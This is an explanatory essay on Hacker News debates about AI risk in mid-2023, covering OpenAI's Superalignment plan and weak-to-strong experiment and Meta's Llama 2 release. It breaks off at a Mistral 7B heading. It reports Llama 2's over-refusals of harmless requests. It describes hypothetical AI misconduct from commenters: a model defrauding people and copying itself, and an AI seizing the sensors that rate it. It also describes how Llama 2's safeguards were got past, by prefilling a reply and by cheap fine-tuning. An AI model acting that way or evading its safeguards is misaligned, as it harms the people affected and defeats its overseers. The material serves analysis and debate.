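# Hacker News on AI Risk, July to September 2023: Superalignment, Llama 2 and the Fear of Regulation

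## How Hacker News works and where the AI debate stood in mid-2023

Hacker News is a discussion site whose readers are mainly programmers and startup founders. The programmer and investor Paul Graham started it in 2007, and Y Combinator, the startup investor he co-founded, owns it. Users submit links, vote on them and comment underneath. A link and its comments make up a thread.

In the third quarter of 2023 the site's users argued about the risks of artificial intelligence and about who should control it. Four announcements in July prompted these arguments. OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in most fields. Meta released Llama 2, a language model with open weights, so anyone could download the numbers the model had learned in training and run or modify it. Seven companies made voluntary safety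 commitments to the White House, and four developers founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Many commenters feared that safety rules would put openly released models at a disadvantage. They were mostly thinking of licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. Volunteer projects usually cannot afford the lawyers and audits that a large company can. Economists use the term regulatory capture for the general problem of firms shaping the regulation that covers them to their own advantage, at the expense of rivals or the public.

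### From submission to front page

A new link starts on a page of recent submissions that few people read. If it gathers votes quickly it moves to the front page, where most readers first see it. Each vote adds a point, and stories, unlike comments, have no downvote button. According to the FAQ of Hacker News, the basic algorithm divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission. Graham published an early version of the code, which works out roughly as follows:

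score = (P − 1)^0.8 ÷ (T + 2)^1.8 × penalties

P is the number of points and T is the story's age in hours. The first exponent is below one, so each further vote counts for a little less than the last. The second is well above one, so a story's score falls quickly with age. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) notes that time has more effect than votes. A story with 100 points after two hours scores about 3.3. After twelve hours, it would need about 1,660 points for the same score. The penalties are multipliers. In the published code, for example, a text post without a link keeps only 40% of its score. The live site has changed since then and its operators do not publish the current code, so the exponents are only a guide to how it ranked stories in 2023.

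In practice, the ranking follows the formula only roughly. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) found that the software recalculated a story's place only when somebody voted for it, except for one story picked at random from the top 50 every 30 seconds. A story could therefore stay too high for many minutes. Other stories ranked lower than their points and age predicted, including three of the top ten on one morning in November 2013. One of the three was a *New York Times* story about a secret trade agreement. One cause of low rankings was a penalty for controversy, which applied once a story had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes.

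The FAQ confirms that such a mechanism exists, listing "software which demotes overheated discussions" among the things that affect rank, along with user flags, anti-abuse software, weights on particular accounts or sites, and action by moderators. Users flag a post when they think it breaks the guidelines or does not belong on the site. Enough flags kill the post, which hides it from most readers, but experienced users can vouch for it to bring it back. In a thread on Hacker News (2014), a critic claimed that the algorithm penalised stories about social issues. Someone who wrote as if they ran the site attributed the effect to user flags and to software that detects groups voting together. They also acknowledged temporary penalties on waves of similar stories, such as those about the National Security Agency, to keep follow-ups from clogging the front page.

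All this matters for AI policy, which produces both heated threads and runs of near-identical news stories. In one early snapshot, the Superalignment thread had 87 points and 84 comments. Four more comments without another vote would have pushed it over the 2013 controversy threshold. It is unknown whether the software demoted the thread, but a low score for such a thread doesn't necessarily mean that readers lacked interest.

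Comments rank by votes and age, as stories do, with replies nested beneath the comment they answer. Users above a certain karma (roughly, the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes) can also vote comments down, and the text of an unpopular comment fades. The site shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it, so readers of an old thread can see which comment ranked highest but not by how many votes.

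Threads close to new comments after two weeks, so each one records first reactions and can't include later corrections. The Superalignment thread opened on July 5 and would have closed around July 19, one day after Meta released Llama 2.

### What a thread is evidence of

That short life also makes the site useful to a historian. Commenters can edit a comment for only a couple of hours, so a prediction from July 2023 still reads as it did before anyone knew the outcome. Many commenters build software for a living, and in 2023 some were running language models on their own machines or paying OpenAI for access to its models. They could describe how a licence clause or a price change would affect their work, in more detail than an opinion survey would collect.

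Hacker News is a poor guide to how many people held a view. Users don't have to give a name, occupation or country when they register, so nobody can tell what share of commenters were programmers, or whether they resembled programmers elsewhere. Commenters also chose whether to take part, and people who are annoyed by an announcement have more reason to write than people who find it sensible.

A high score shows that a subject caught readers' attention, but not what they thought of it. According to the FAQ, users should vote for a story because they find it intellectually interesting, and the top story of July 2023, with 3,699 points, was the death of the hacker Kevin Mitnick. Scores also depend partly on luck. One story was submitted three times within two days; the first two submissions got 6 upvotes in total, and the third got 437.

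The site's ownership is a further complication, because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was president of its owner, Y Combinator, from 2014 to 2019. The FAQ says the site's staff are editorially independent and moderate less when the topic is Y Combinator or one of its startups. Outsiders cannot check that, although hostility to Altman was never hard to find on the site.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, ranks the most upvoted Hacker News links each month. Llama 2 came second in July 2023. The other AI stories above 554 points were about things readers could use or examine, such as OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-4, a guide to running Llama 2 at home, and cheap computing time for startups. None was about AI risk or regulation, so any threads about Superalignment, the White House commitments or the Frontier Model Forum apparently finished at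 554 points or fewer. Similarly, the twenty highest-rated stories in *Weekly Hacker News for the 7 days ending 2023-07-08* (2023) include the GPT-4 interface but not Superalignment, which OpenAI had announced a day earlier.

The same ranking gives some idea of the site's mood when AI licensing came up. Between July 21 and July 27, six threads above 554 points dealt with Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites check whether a visitor's browser and device were in an approved state. Other threads concerned British plans that threatened encrypted messaging. These disputes were about whether a company or a government may decide what software people run. Readers probably brought their suspicion of such control to AI as well, though scores alone cannot prove it.

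### What commenters brought with them from the spring

Meta announced the first LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs the models on an ordinary laptop. Many Hacker News users took up running models this way as a hobby.

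Both camps could cite the leak as evidence. It showed that a developer cannot recall weights once they are out, which is the main reason for caution about releasing a dangerous model. But by July the public knew of no disaster traceable to LLaMA, and people who had spent four months tinkering with it found the warnings hard to believe. Their experience covered only models weaker than the best of the day, so it could not show what would happen after the release of much stronger ones. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had weighed the risks before it distributed the model.

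Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate subcommittee where Altman had testified on May 16. Altman invited "regulatory interventions" by governments, as Confino (2023) recalled in *Fortune*, and proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety standards. People who feared regulatory capture took this as their main evidence, since the head of the leading company was asking for a permit system in its own market. Altman also told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. How reassuring that was depended on where the agency would set the threshold and whether it would stay there as cheap models improved.

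Six days later Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called "Governance of superintelligence". They wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields, and suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They wrote that companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold should be free to work without licences or audits. OpenAI had now said twice in one month that hobbyists should be exempt. Critics had to argue either that the exemption was insincere or that it would not last. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

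On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did two pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio, who worked at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. The executives' signatures invited the reply that companies were advertising the power of their own products, but commercial interest does not explain the whole list.

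Writers elsewhere also felt that openness was under attack. In July the researcher Nathan Lambert credited Meta with "not backing down from pressure against open source" in *Llama 2*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects.

### Timeline, July to September 2023

- July 5: OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announces a new team and a four-year goal. Early snapshot: 87 points, 84 comments.
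- July 5: "AI weights are not open 'source'" appears among the Hacker News titles that Kamal Reader (2023) republished. No count.
- July 6: OpenAI makes its GPT-4 programming interface generally available. 763 points, 546 comments.
- July 10: Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that licensing would concentrate power. An essay from outside Hacker News; no count.
- July 11: "GPT-4 details leaked?" links to claims about how OpenAI built the model. 661 points, 621 comments.
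- July 18: Meta releases Llama 2. 2,268 points, 820 comments.
- July 21: The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies, the subject of Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. No count.
- July 23: Llama2.c, a program that runs Llama 2 from a single file of code, reaches the site. 707 points, 165 comments.
- July 25: "Guide to running Llama 2 locally". 683 points, 170 comments.
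- July 26: Anthropic (2023), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum. No count.
- September 8: Blumenthal and Hawley publish a framework for an AI law that includes licensing. No count.
- September 12: Eight more firms have joined the White House commitments, according to Slashdot's *Adobe, Others Join White House's Voluntary Commitments on AI* (2023), on a separate discussion site. No Hacker News count.

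All the counts except Superalignment's were recorded long after the threads had closed, and early counts can be much lower. An early snapshot of the Llama 2 thread had 586 points and 174 comments, about a quarter of its later points and a fifth of its later comments. The Superalignment thread may have grown just as much after its count of 84 comments was recorded. Late counts also differ slightly. A stored copy of the Llama 2 thread has 859 comments, while the Hugging Face data has 820.

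Because of that stored copy, Llama 2 is the only one of the four announcements whose Hacker News discussion can be read at length. Only the early count is available for Superalignment. The nearest readable substitute is a thread with 149 points and 201 comments on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper that OpenAI's Superalignment researchers published in December 2023. The thread on whether weights count as open source survives only as a title. No thread or count has turned up for the White House commitments or the Frontier Model Forum, so evidence of how programmers received them has to come from related threads and other sites.

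Several websites also published machine-written digests of the Hacker News front page. They show that a thread existed and roughly what came up in it, but they are not evidence of what anyone wrote. For example, one digest of the Llama 2 thread presents a user's comment about the licence as the contents of an "article".

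## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and the doubts about it

OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to work out how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI did not yet know how to control it. The company promised the work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

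The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 units, spread over four years. If OpenAI had 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 would be 2% of the total. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, predicted that the pledge would shrink to a tiny fraction in this way. Other readers overlooked the qualifier, including the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Outsiders could not check the pledge, because the announcement gave no number of chips or yearly schedule.

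### How the plan was supposed to work

At the time, OpenAI aligned its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. This works only while people can recognise a good answer. If a model writes a program too complicated for its reviewers to follow, they may reward code that merely looks correct. Leike and Sutskever expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than the people supervising them.

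They proposed to have AI do the research. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of compute, and use its findings to align stronger systems, one generation after another. The first automated researcher would itself have to be aligned, and OpenAI set out three steps for that:

1. Train it with help from other AI systems. One model might point out mistakes in another's work, so that a human judge could rate the work accurately. OpenAI called this scalable oversight. Some tasks would still be too hard to judge, so the team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
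2. Check the trained model. Automated searches would look for inputs that make it behave badly. Other automated tools would examine the inside of the network for problems that its behaviour does not reveal.
3. Test the whole procedure on models that the team had deliberately trained to be misaligned, to see whether the checks caught them.

Programmers do something similar to the third step when they plant bugs in a program to see whether their tests catch them. A failure is informative, but a pass covers only the kinds of misalignment the researchers thought to create. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever mentioned a harder case, in which a model detects the supervision during training and undermines it. They also set a demanding standard for success, which was to convince other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments.

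In an interview later that summer, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. The team could start with the easier problem of aligning the next generation of models.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first substantial result in December 2023. It concerned a basic difficulty in the plan: the supervisor will one day be less capable than the system it supervises. Nobody can yet test this with humans and a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small, old model in place of the humans. They trained a model of about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, on correct answers to a set of tasks. Then they had it label new examples and trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones.

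If GPT-4 had simply copied its teacher, it would have scored no better than its teacher. To measure how much better it did, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the two models it had recovered:

gap recovered = (T − W) ÷ (S − W)

W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and T is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels. If W is 60, S is 90 and T is 75, the strong model has recovered half the gap between W and S.

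According to Best of AI's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to* (2023), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, GPT-4 performed 20% to 70% better than its teacher on language tasks but did less well on chess puzzles. With the researchers' best method, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, still well short of its full ability. GPT-4 probably outperformed its teacher because it had already learned a great deal about such tasks in its earlier training, so even faulty labels were enough to show it what to do. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison might be too optimistic, because a superintelligent model would know a lot about how humans think and could easily learn their mistakes along with their intentions.

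### What Hacker News users objected to

Most of the recorded objections come from the December thread on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Its commenters wrote a month after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman, which may have made them more cynical than readers were in July.

The user righthand was "pretty sure it’s 99% PR" when OpenAI talked about safety, because the company never defined the word. og_kalu replied that the research was about control, meaning that a system given a task should not do something its user really doesn't want. JZL003 compared OpenAI to makers of self-driving cars who discuss moral dilemmas while traffic cones still confuse their cars. On this view, talk of superintelligence distracts people from the faults of existing products.

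Some critics went further and saw the warnings as advertising. A company that says its product might one day end humanity is also telling investors it will be immensely powerful, and giving lawmakers a reason to restrict its rivals. In an online discussion of the team's closure in May 2024, one commenter wrote that OpenAI was now big enough to drop the charade, since nobody who had watched a chatbot make things up could honestly see it as an existential threat. Another asked how the closure was consistent with Altman's argument for limiting other people's access to the technology.

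People who were very worried about AI made a similar accusation. A commenter on the EA Forum called the team window-dressing and argued that an ethical company would stop making its models more capable until it had solved alignment. People with opposite views of the danger therefore shared the suspicion that the team was PR. That suspicion doesn't show which view is right, because a company can profit from talking about a real risk. It was more useful for judging how far to rely on OpenAI's promises.

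Hacker News user nojvek asked "Align to who?" and suggested US citizens and OpenAI's shareholders as possible answers. The user added that any alignment is to somebody's values, which could be "detrimental" to somebody else. Another user, guybedo, doubted that humans could align a superintelligence when they had never managed to stop crime and war. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only "human intent" and left wider social questions to other work at the company, so the plan didn't settle whose values to use. Even if everyone agreed on the values, somebody would still have to solve the technical problem of getting the system to follow them. But solving it would make nojvek's question more urgent, since whoever gave the instructions would have a great deal of power.

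The longest argument in the thread was about whether language models could lead to human-level AI. Wavemode thought they could not, because they learn from the outputs of human intelligence and never see its inputs. Wavemode argued that you can't predict the weather from a record of which days were rainy; you need data on air currents and fronts. Og_kalu answered that models had learned to generate new proteins from protein sequences alone, without being taught the underlying chemistry. Bayindirh made a related claim, that an AI could never go beyond the sum of human knowledge. AI systems have since produced original results in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with such a limit. Wavemode's argument is harder to test, because developers now train models on images and on feedback from the models' own attempts at tasks, as well as on human text. Esafak pointed out that the problem OpenAI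 was trying to solve would arise with those models too.

Other users thought that the experiment missed the point. The user tycho-newman argued that the method would fail because "a super intelligent AI will outsmart its supervisor". Another user, wg0, sarcastically summarized the experiment as an "inferior clueless model" making a better one less intelligent, after which OpenAI concluded that humans could command a superintelligence. Oersted explained that the small model was only a stand-in for human supervisors. That clears up the confusion about the experiment's purpose, but it doesn't address tycho-newman's worry, because GPT-4 had no reason to deceive GPT-2. The experiment measured how well GPT-4 learned from bad labels, not whether it would resist or mislead a teacher.

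Logicchains raised a more philosophical objection and thought the project contradicted itself. An AI at least as capable of critical thinking as a human could decide that OpenAI's wishes were not in its own interest, so nobody could reliably align it. Veedrac agreed that a system might follow its own goals by default, but said this made alignment hard and interesting rather than hopeless. Cwillu said that if logicchains was right, stopping all development might be a good idea, though few of the sceptics who called control impossible seemed to want that.

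Commenters who took the risk seriously argued that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious. Edanm pointed out that a person asked to throw you a basketball knows to throw it gently, towards your hands and away from anything breakable, but programmers have found it very hard to write such assumptions down. Not2b described a language model with access to email and websites whose owner tells it to make money and avoid detection. It might defraud people and buy server time for copies of itself without having any thoughts or feelings. Both examples involve a system pursuing a badly specified goal, and they apply to AI well below superintelligence.

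### Circularity, speed and Leike's replies

On LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, commenters mostly accepted that superintelligence was possible but attacked the plan. One argued that you can't safely use a superintelligent system to solve alignment unless you have already solved it. This commenter thought a single human-level AI researcher might be safe, but that nobody knew how to run a million fast copies safely. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, the host had described the goal as a "trustworthy" AI researcher that would solve the rest of the problem. The critics doubted that anyone could confirm it was trustworthy before relying on it.

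Another LessWrong commenter replied that the plan isn't circular if checking a proposed solution is easier than inventing one. Humans would then need to align only a human-level system and check its ideas, and that system could help supervise the next. Much of the disagreement is about whether checking is easier. It is for many mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but this is less clear for research whose flaws would show up only after someone had built a powerful system based on it.

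Leike answered questions on LessWrong. He expected aligning the automated researcher to depend heavily on scalable oversight, but said the team would also need the plan's other methods. He thought the important question was whether a capable AI could slip malicious code past a motivated human assisted by a similarly capable AI. That is narrower than asking whether a human can outwit a superintelligence, and researchers can study it on existing models. But it assumes that the assisting AI reports what it finds and doesn't help the system under review.

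A participant in the same discussion described a dilemma for the supervisors. If they judge an AI's proposed actions, they may reject good ideas, because the AI knows more than they do about the consequences. If they judge the results instead, the AI could get the best rating by taking control of the sensors or computers that report them. The participant considered neither problem serious yet but expected the second to become so. Another LessWrong commenter worried that an AI trained to do alignment research would have to study deception and human blind spots.

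Another objection, raised on the EA Forum, was that the plan would speed up the development of dangerous AI. If OpenAI needed a human-level automated researcher to make AI safe, it could justify building one in the name of safety. A defender of the plan thought that a system might be good at alignment research without being generally capable, as chess programs are good at chess. The reply was that alignment draws on so many fields that a system able to do it would count as general by any reasonable standard. The reply seems stronger for the researcher OpenAI described, since much of the skill needed to run alignment experiments also helps in building more capable models.

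In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praised the commitment of resources but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike replied to this post too, "in excellent fashion" according to Mowshowitz's later newsletter *AI #21*.

### The end of the team

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Blaze. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

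OpenAI also never fulfilled the 20% commitment, according to Fortune. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The qualifier "to date" can't easily explain such a low figure. OpenAI's total compute would have had to grow tenfold between July 2023 and May 2024 for 2% of it to equal 20% of what the company had secured at the start, and twentyfold for 1% to do so. OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of the compute later in the four years, but it closed the team that was supposed to use it.

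These events support the people who distrusted the announcement, at least about the company's priorities. They fit less well with the idea that the researchers were only there for show, since Leike resigned and criticised the company in public. In the online discussion of the closure, someone who had managed large engineering organisations defended the decision, arguing that separate risk teams either overreach or are ignored, and that the people who build a product should be responsible for its dangers. Others replied that a team guarding against catastrophe should be free to disregard business value.

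OpenAI broke up the team before it had built an automated alignment researcher, so the closure did not show whether the plan was circular. The original deadline falls in July 2027. By December 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so an automated researcher sounds less far-fetched than it did in 2023. But methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect, and nobody has met the test that Leike and Sutskever set, which was to convince the field that superintelligence alignment has been solved.

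## Llama 2 and the argument over releasing model weights

Meta released Llama 2 two weeks after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, and let almost anyone download the weights. OpenAI kept the weights of its best models private. Most comments in the Hacker News thread on the release were about how good the model was, what the licence allowed and why Meta was giving it away. About one in fifteen mentioned safety in any sense, usually to complain that the model refused harmless requests. Perhaps a dozen considered what harm people might do with the weights, and hardly anyone argued that Meta should have withheld them.

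### What Meta released

*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta trained them on 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of public text, about 40% more than it had used for the first LLaMA. Each size came as a base model, which only continues the text it receives, and a chat model, which was trained further to answer questions and decline dangerous ones.

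For the safety part of that training, Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI did. Workers wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers and picked the safest replies, and Meta scored safety separately from helpfulness. More than 350 people also tried to get unsafe answers from the models. During development, each tester's successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from an average of 1.8 per hour to 0.45. Users could download both the base models and the chat models. In a standard test for toxic text, the largest base model produced it 24.6% of the time and the largest chat model 0.01%.

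Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back, saying it had not had enough time to test it. Some Hacker News users were suspicious, including DebtDeflation, who pointed out that this was about the largest model a home graphics card could handle and suspected that Meta wanted people to rent the larger model from Microsoft's cloud service. Another user, swyx, found a chart in the paper showing about twice as many safety violations for the 34-billion version, which supports Meta's explanation. The chart doesn't explain why Meta also withheld the 34-billion base model while releasing a larger base model with no safety tuning.

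Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows free commercial use, with several conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, and Meta may refuse.
- Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.
- Users must follow a policy that bans, among other things, military and nuclear uses, malware, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure.
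- Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.

### The benchmark scores

The thread opens with a list of test results from the user lappa, who was pleased that an open model was approaching GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, lappa reported a score of 63.9 for Llama 2, against 63.4 for the first LLaMA, 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. The user redox99 replied that the Llama 2 figure was wrong.

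Meta's paper gives 68.9. The two numbers belong to different models: lappa had copied the score of the 70-billion chat model from a public leaderboard, while the paper reports the base model. But the first LLaMA's 63.4 is also a base-model score, so lappa's list made five and a half points of progress look like half a point. It also put Llama 2 six points behind GPT-3.5, when the base model was only about one point behind. The paper's other comparisons were less flattering:

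| Test | Llama 2 70B (base) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Lambert reached much the same conclusion in Interconnects. He was convinced for the first time that an open model was at ChatGPT's level, except at coding.

Gitgud, the first to reply to lappa, asked whether developers might be training models on the test questions. Pclmulqdq thought OpenAI had a strong incentive to do so because good scores served as advertising, and compared it to hardware companies that tune their products for benchmarks. Famouswaffles answered that OpenAI published no scores for GPT-3.5 until months after its release and that most ChatGPT users had never heard of these tests. Stu2b50 argued that even if developers never train on a test, they keep the design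 choices that raise its score, so the score gradually becomes less informative.

In an appendix to the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues reported searching the training data for long runs of text that matched the test questions. About 11% of the MMLU questions were almost entirely present. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 78.2 on those and 68.0 on the questions with little or no overlap. Since most questions were clean, the leak raised the overall score by only 0.9 points. Gitgud's suspicion was correct, but the effect was too small to change the ranking. The search could miss reworded questions, and OpenAI had published too little about its training data for outsiders to run the same check on GPT-4.

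Many users preferred to test the model themselves. Jug asked whether hippos can swim, and Llama 2 called them excellent swimmers. Hippos walk along the bottom, and users argued at length over whether that counts as swimming. Dowwie asked which of two multipacks was the better deal, and the model chose the one that cost more per ounce. Such tests are hard to leak in advance, but a single answer is weak evidence about a model that may answer differently the next time.

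### Whether Llama 2 was open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and several Hacker News users objected at once. RobotToaster wrote that the licence broke points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, which forbid discrimination against groups of people and fields of use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, made the same objection in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It saw the 700-million-user clause as discrimination against some users and the use policy as discrimination against some purposes. It objected only to Meta calling Llama 2 open source and did not dispute the company's right to set such terms.

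The Open Source Initiative also gave a practical reason for the rule, which is that nobody can predict what software will be useful for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence let people try it there. Meta's ban on critical infrastructure might block something valuable. Even a requirement to obey the law causes trouble when countries' laws conflict or a law is unjust.

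Forrestthewoods replied that "open source" no longer has a single meaning. Frabcus said that people had fought over this in the 1990s and settled on one definition because companies kept stretching the term. Yieldcrv didn't care about the name as long as the model was free to use commercially. That was reasonable for most people in the thread, since the user limit would never affect them. The name mattered more for policy, because if lawmakers exempt "open source" from a rule, a company could claim the exemption while keeping control over who may use its model.

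The limit applied to fewer companies than many commenters assumed. As rahimnathwani noticed, it counted users only at the release date, so a startup that later grew past 700 million users could keep using Llama 2. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. Jahewson suggested calling such licences "de-FANGed", after the acronym for the big technology companies.

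The ban on improving other models affected more people, because developers often use a strong model's answers to train a smaller one. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the clause also hindered safety research, such as using Llama 2 to label what the parts of another model do. Anothernewdude doubted that Meta could enforce the ban, because a user could pass the output to someone who had never accepted the licence. Anothernewdude also argued that Meta would have to be careful about claiming rights over output, since authors could then claim rights over a model trained on their writing.

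Some commenters feared that Meta could withdraw the licence whenever it liked. The commenter ineedasername read the licence and correctly noted that Meta could end it only if the user broke the terms. However, those terms include the use policy, which the licence incorporates through a link to Meta's website, so a business might reasonably worry about what happens if Meta changes that page.

### Why Meta gave it away

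Touvron and colleagues wrote that openness would let more people find and fix problems, spread expertise beyond a few companies and help small businesses. Hacker News users mostly looked for a commercial reason for the release. The most popular explanation was "commoditize your complement", a strategy in which a company makes the products people use alongside its own as cheap as possible. Phone makers, for example, sell more phones when apps cost little.

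El_nahual objected that cheap language models don't make people want more social media, so they are not a complement to Facebook. El_nahual thought Meta was only making sure that no rival could own a technology Meta might need. Whimsicalism, who had first called the models a complement, agreed. Austhrow743 defended part of the original argument, pointing out that Meta earns its money from advertising and that language models help advertisers write advertisements. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst quoted by Robison, thought Meta wanted to become the default supplier and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price.

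Cedarseagull suggested that free research would give Meta something to show competition regulators, as Bell Labs once did for the American telephone monopoly. Others didn't care about the motive. The user _b compared the release to Amazon's cloud service, which had made money for Amazon and still been useful to everyone else. But the motive did matter for anyone counting on the next version, because a company that releases weights for business reasons can stop when those reasons no longer apply.

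### A model that refused too much

The safety training annoyed people on the first day. Lpolovets asked about "non-investor roles" at venture capital firms, and the chat model's reply included a warning that the phrase might marginalise people because of their investment decisions. Makomk asked about SO(3), the mathematical group of rotations in three dimensions. The model gave a partly wrong explanation and then called the term disrespectful. It also declined to answer the question from the sea shanty about what to do with a drunken sailor.

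Touvron and colleagues at Meta had measured this problem and found that the chat model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts that they had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. They admitted that the tuning sometimes went too far. Several things probably explain why refusals seemed more common in the thread than 0.05%. Users were looking for failures and posted the funniest ones, and some demonstrations added hidden instructions that may have made the model more cautious. The model also picks its words partly at random, so Amilios got a normal answer when repeating the venture capital question.

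Many commenters came to see "safety" as this sort of scolding and wanted to get rid of it. In early August, the developers of Ollama, a program for running models at home, published instructions for using an "uncensored" Llama 2. One example was a recipe for dangerously spicy mayonnaise, which the official chat model would not give. The programmer George Sung had made the uncensored version by training the 7-billion-parameter base model on example conversations without the usual refusals. Sung did not have to remove any safety training, because the base model had none.

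### The case for and against open weights

People who wanted the weights often had ordinary reasons. Jwr hoped to filter spam without sending every email to OpenAI. Others in the thread argued over whether GPT-4 had got worse since its launch, which can't happen to a model stored on one's own disk. Mark_l_watson said the point of such models was independence from hosted services, and that even one much weaker than ChatGPT could be useful for this.

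Whether people could run Llama 2 independently depended on their hardware. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version takes 140 gigabytes of memory. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts that to 35 gigabytes, still more than a single home graphics card held. At 4 bits, the 7-billion version takes 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. In another Hacker News thread, about running Llama 2 locally, one commenter complained that renting a suitable processor cost far more than paying OpenAI. Another put the price of hosting even the smallest version at about $225 a month.

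Open weights also let researchers study the inside of the network and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't do through a company's website. Meta did not release Llama 2's training data, however, which made it harder for outsiders to find out where the model had learned something.

The main argument against release was that nobody can recall the weights once they are public, as the first LLaMA leak had shown. If users find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the company can block the request, close accounts or switch the model off. The Llama 2 licence requires users to delete their copies if Meta terminates the licence, but Meta has no way to find those copies. On release day, ingenieroariel commented that a volunteer had already posted versions converted for home computers.

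Safety tuning gives little protection once people have the weights. Sebzim4500 got the chat model to answer a question about making an incendiary weapon by writing the opening words of its reply. Retraining removes the safeguards more thoroughly. In October 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had used one graphics processor and less than $200 to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat model, on which Meta had spent months. A use policy does not help much either, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

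None of this makes a model dangerous if it contains no dangerous knowledge, so the dispute is about how much harm the weights make possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or another model. Touvron and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons and called the findings "marginal", which supports the decision to release it. They said they had mitigated what they found, but users could strip such protections from the chat model.

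But a developer who releases each new version has to judge its dangers correctly every time, including dangers that appear only when somebody combines the model with new tools. Defenders of openness reply that secrecy has dangers too. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on their honesty, and people who defend computer systems may lack tools that a well-funded attacker has. Nobody in 2023 had measurements that could settle which danger was greater. Users in the Hacker News thread barely raised the question, probably because the model in front of them struggled with simple tasks such as comparing the prices of two multipacks.

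### Mistral 7B and the protest at Meta

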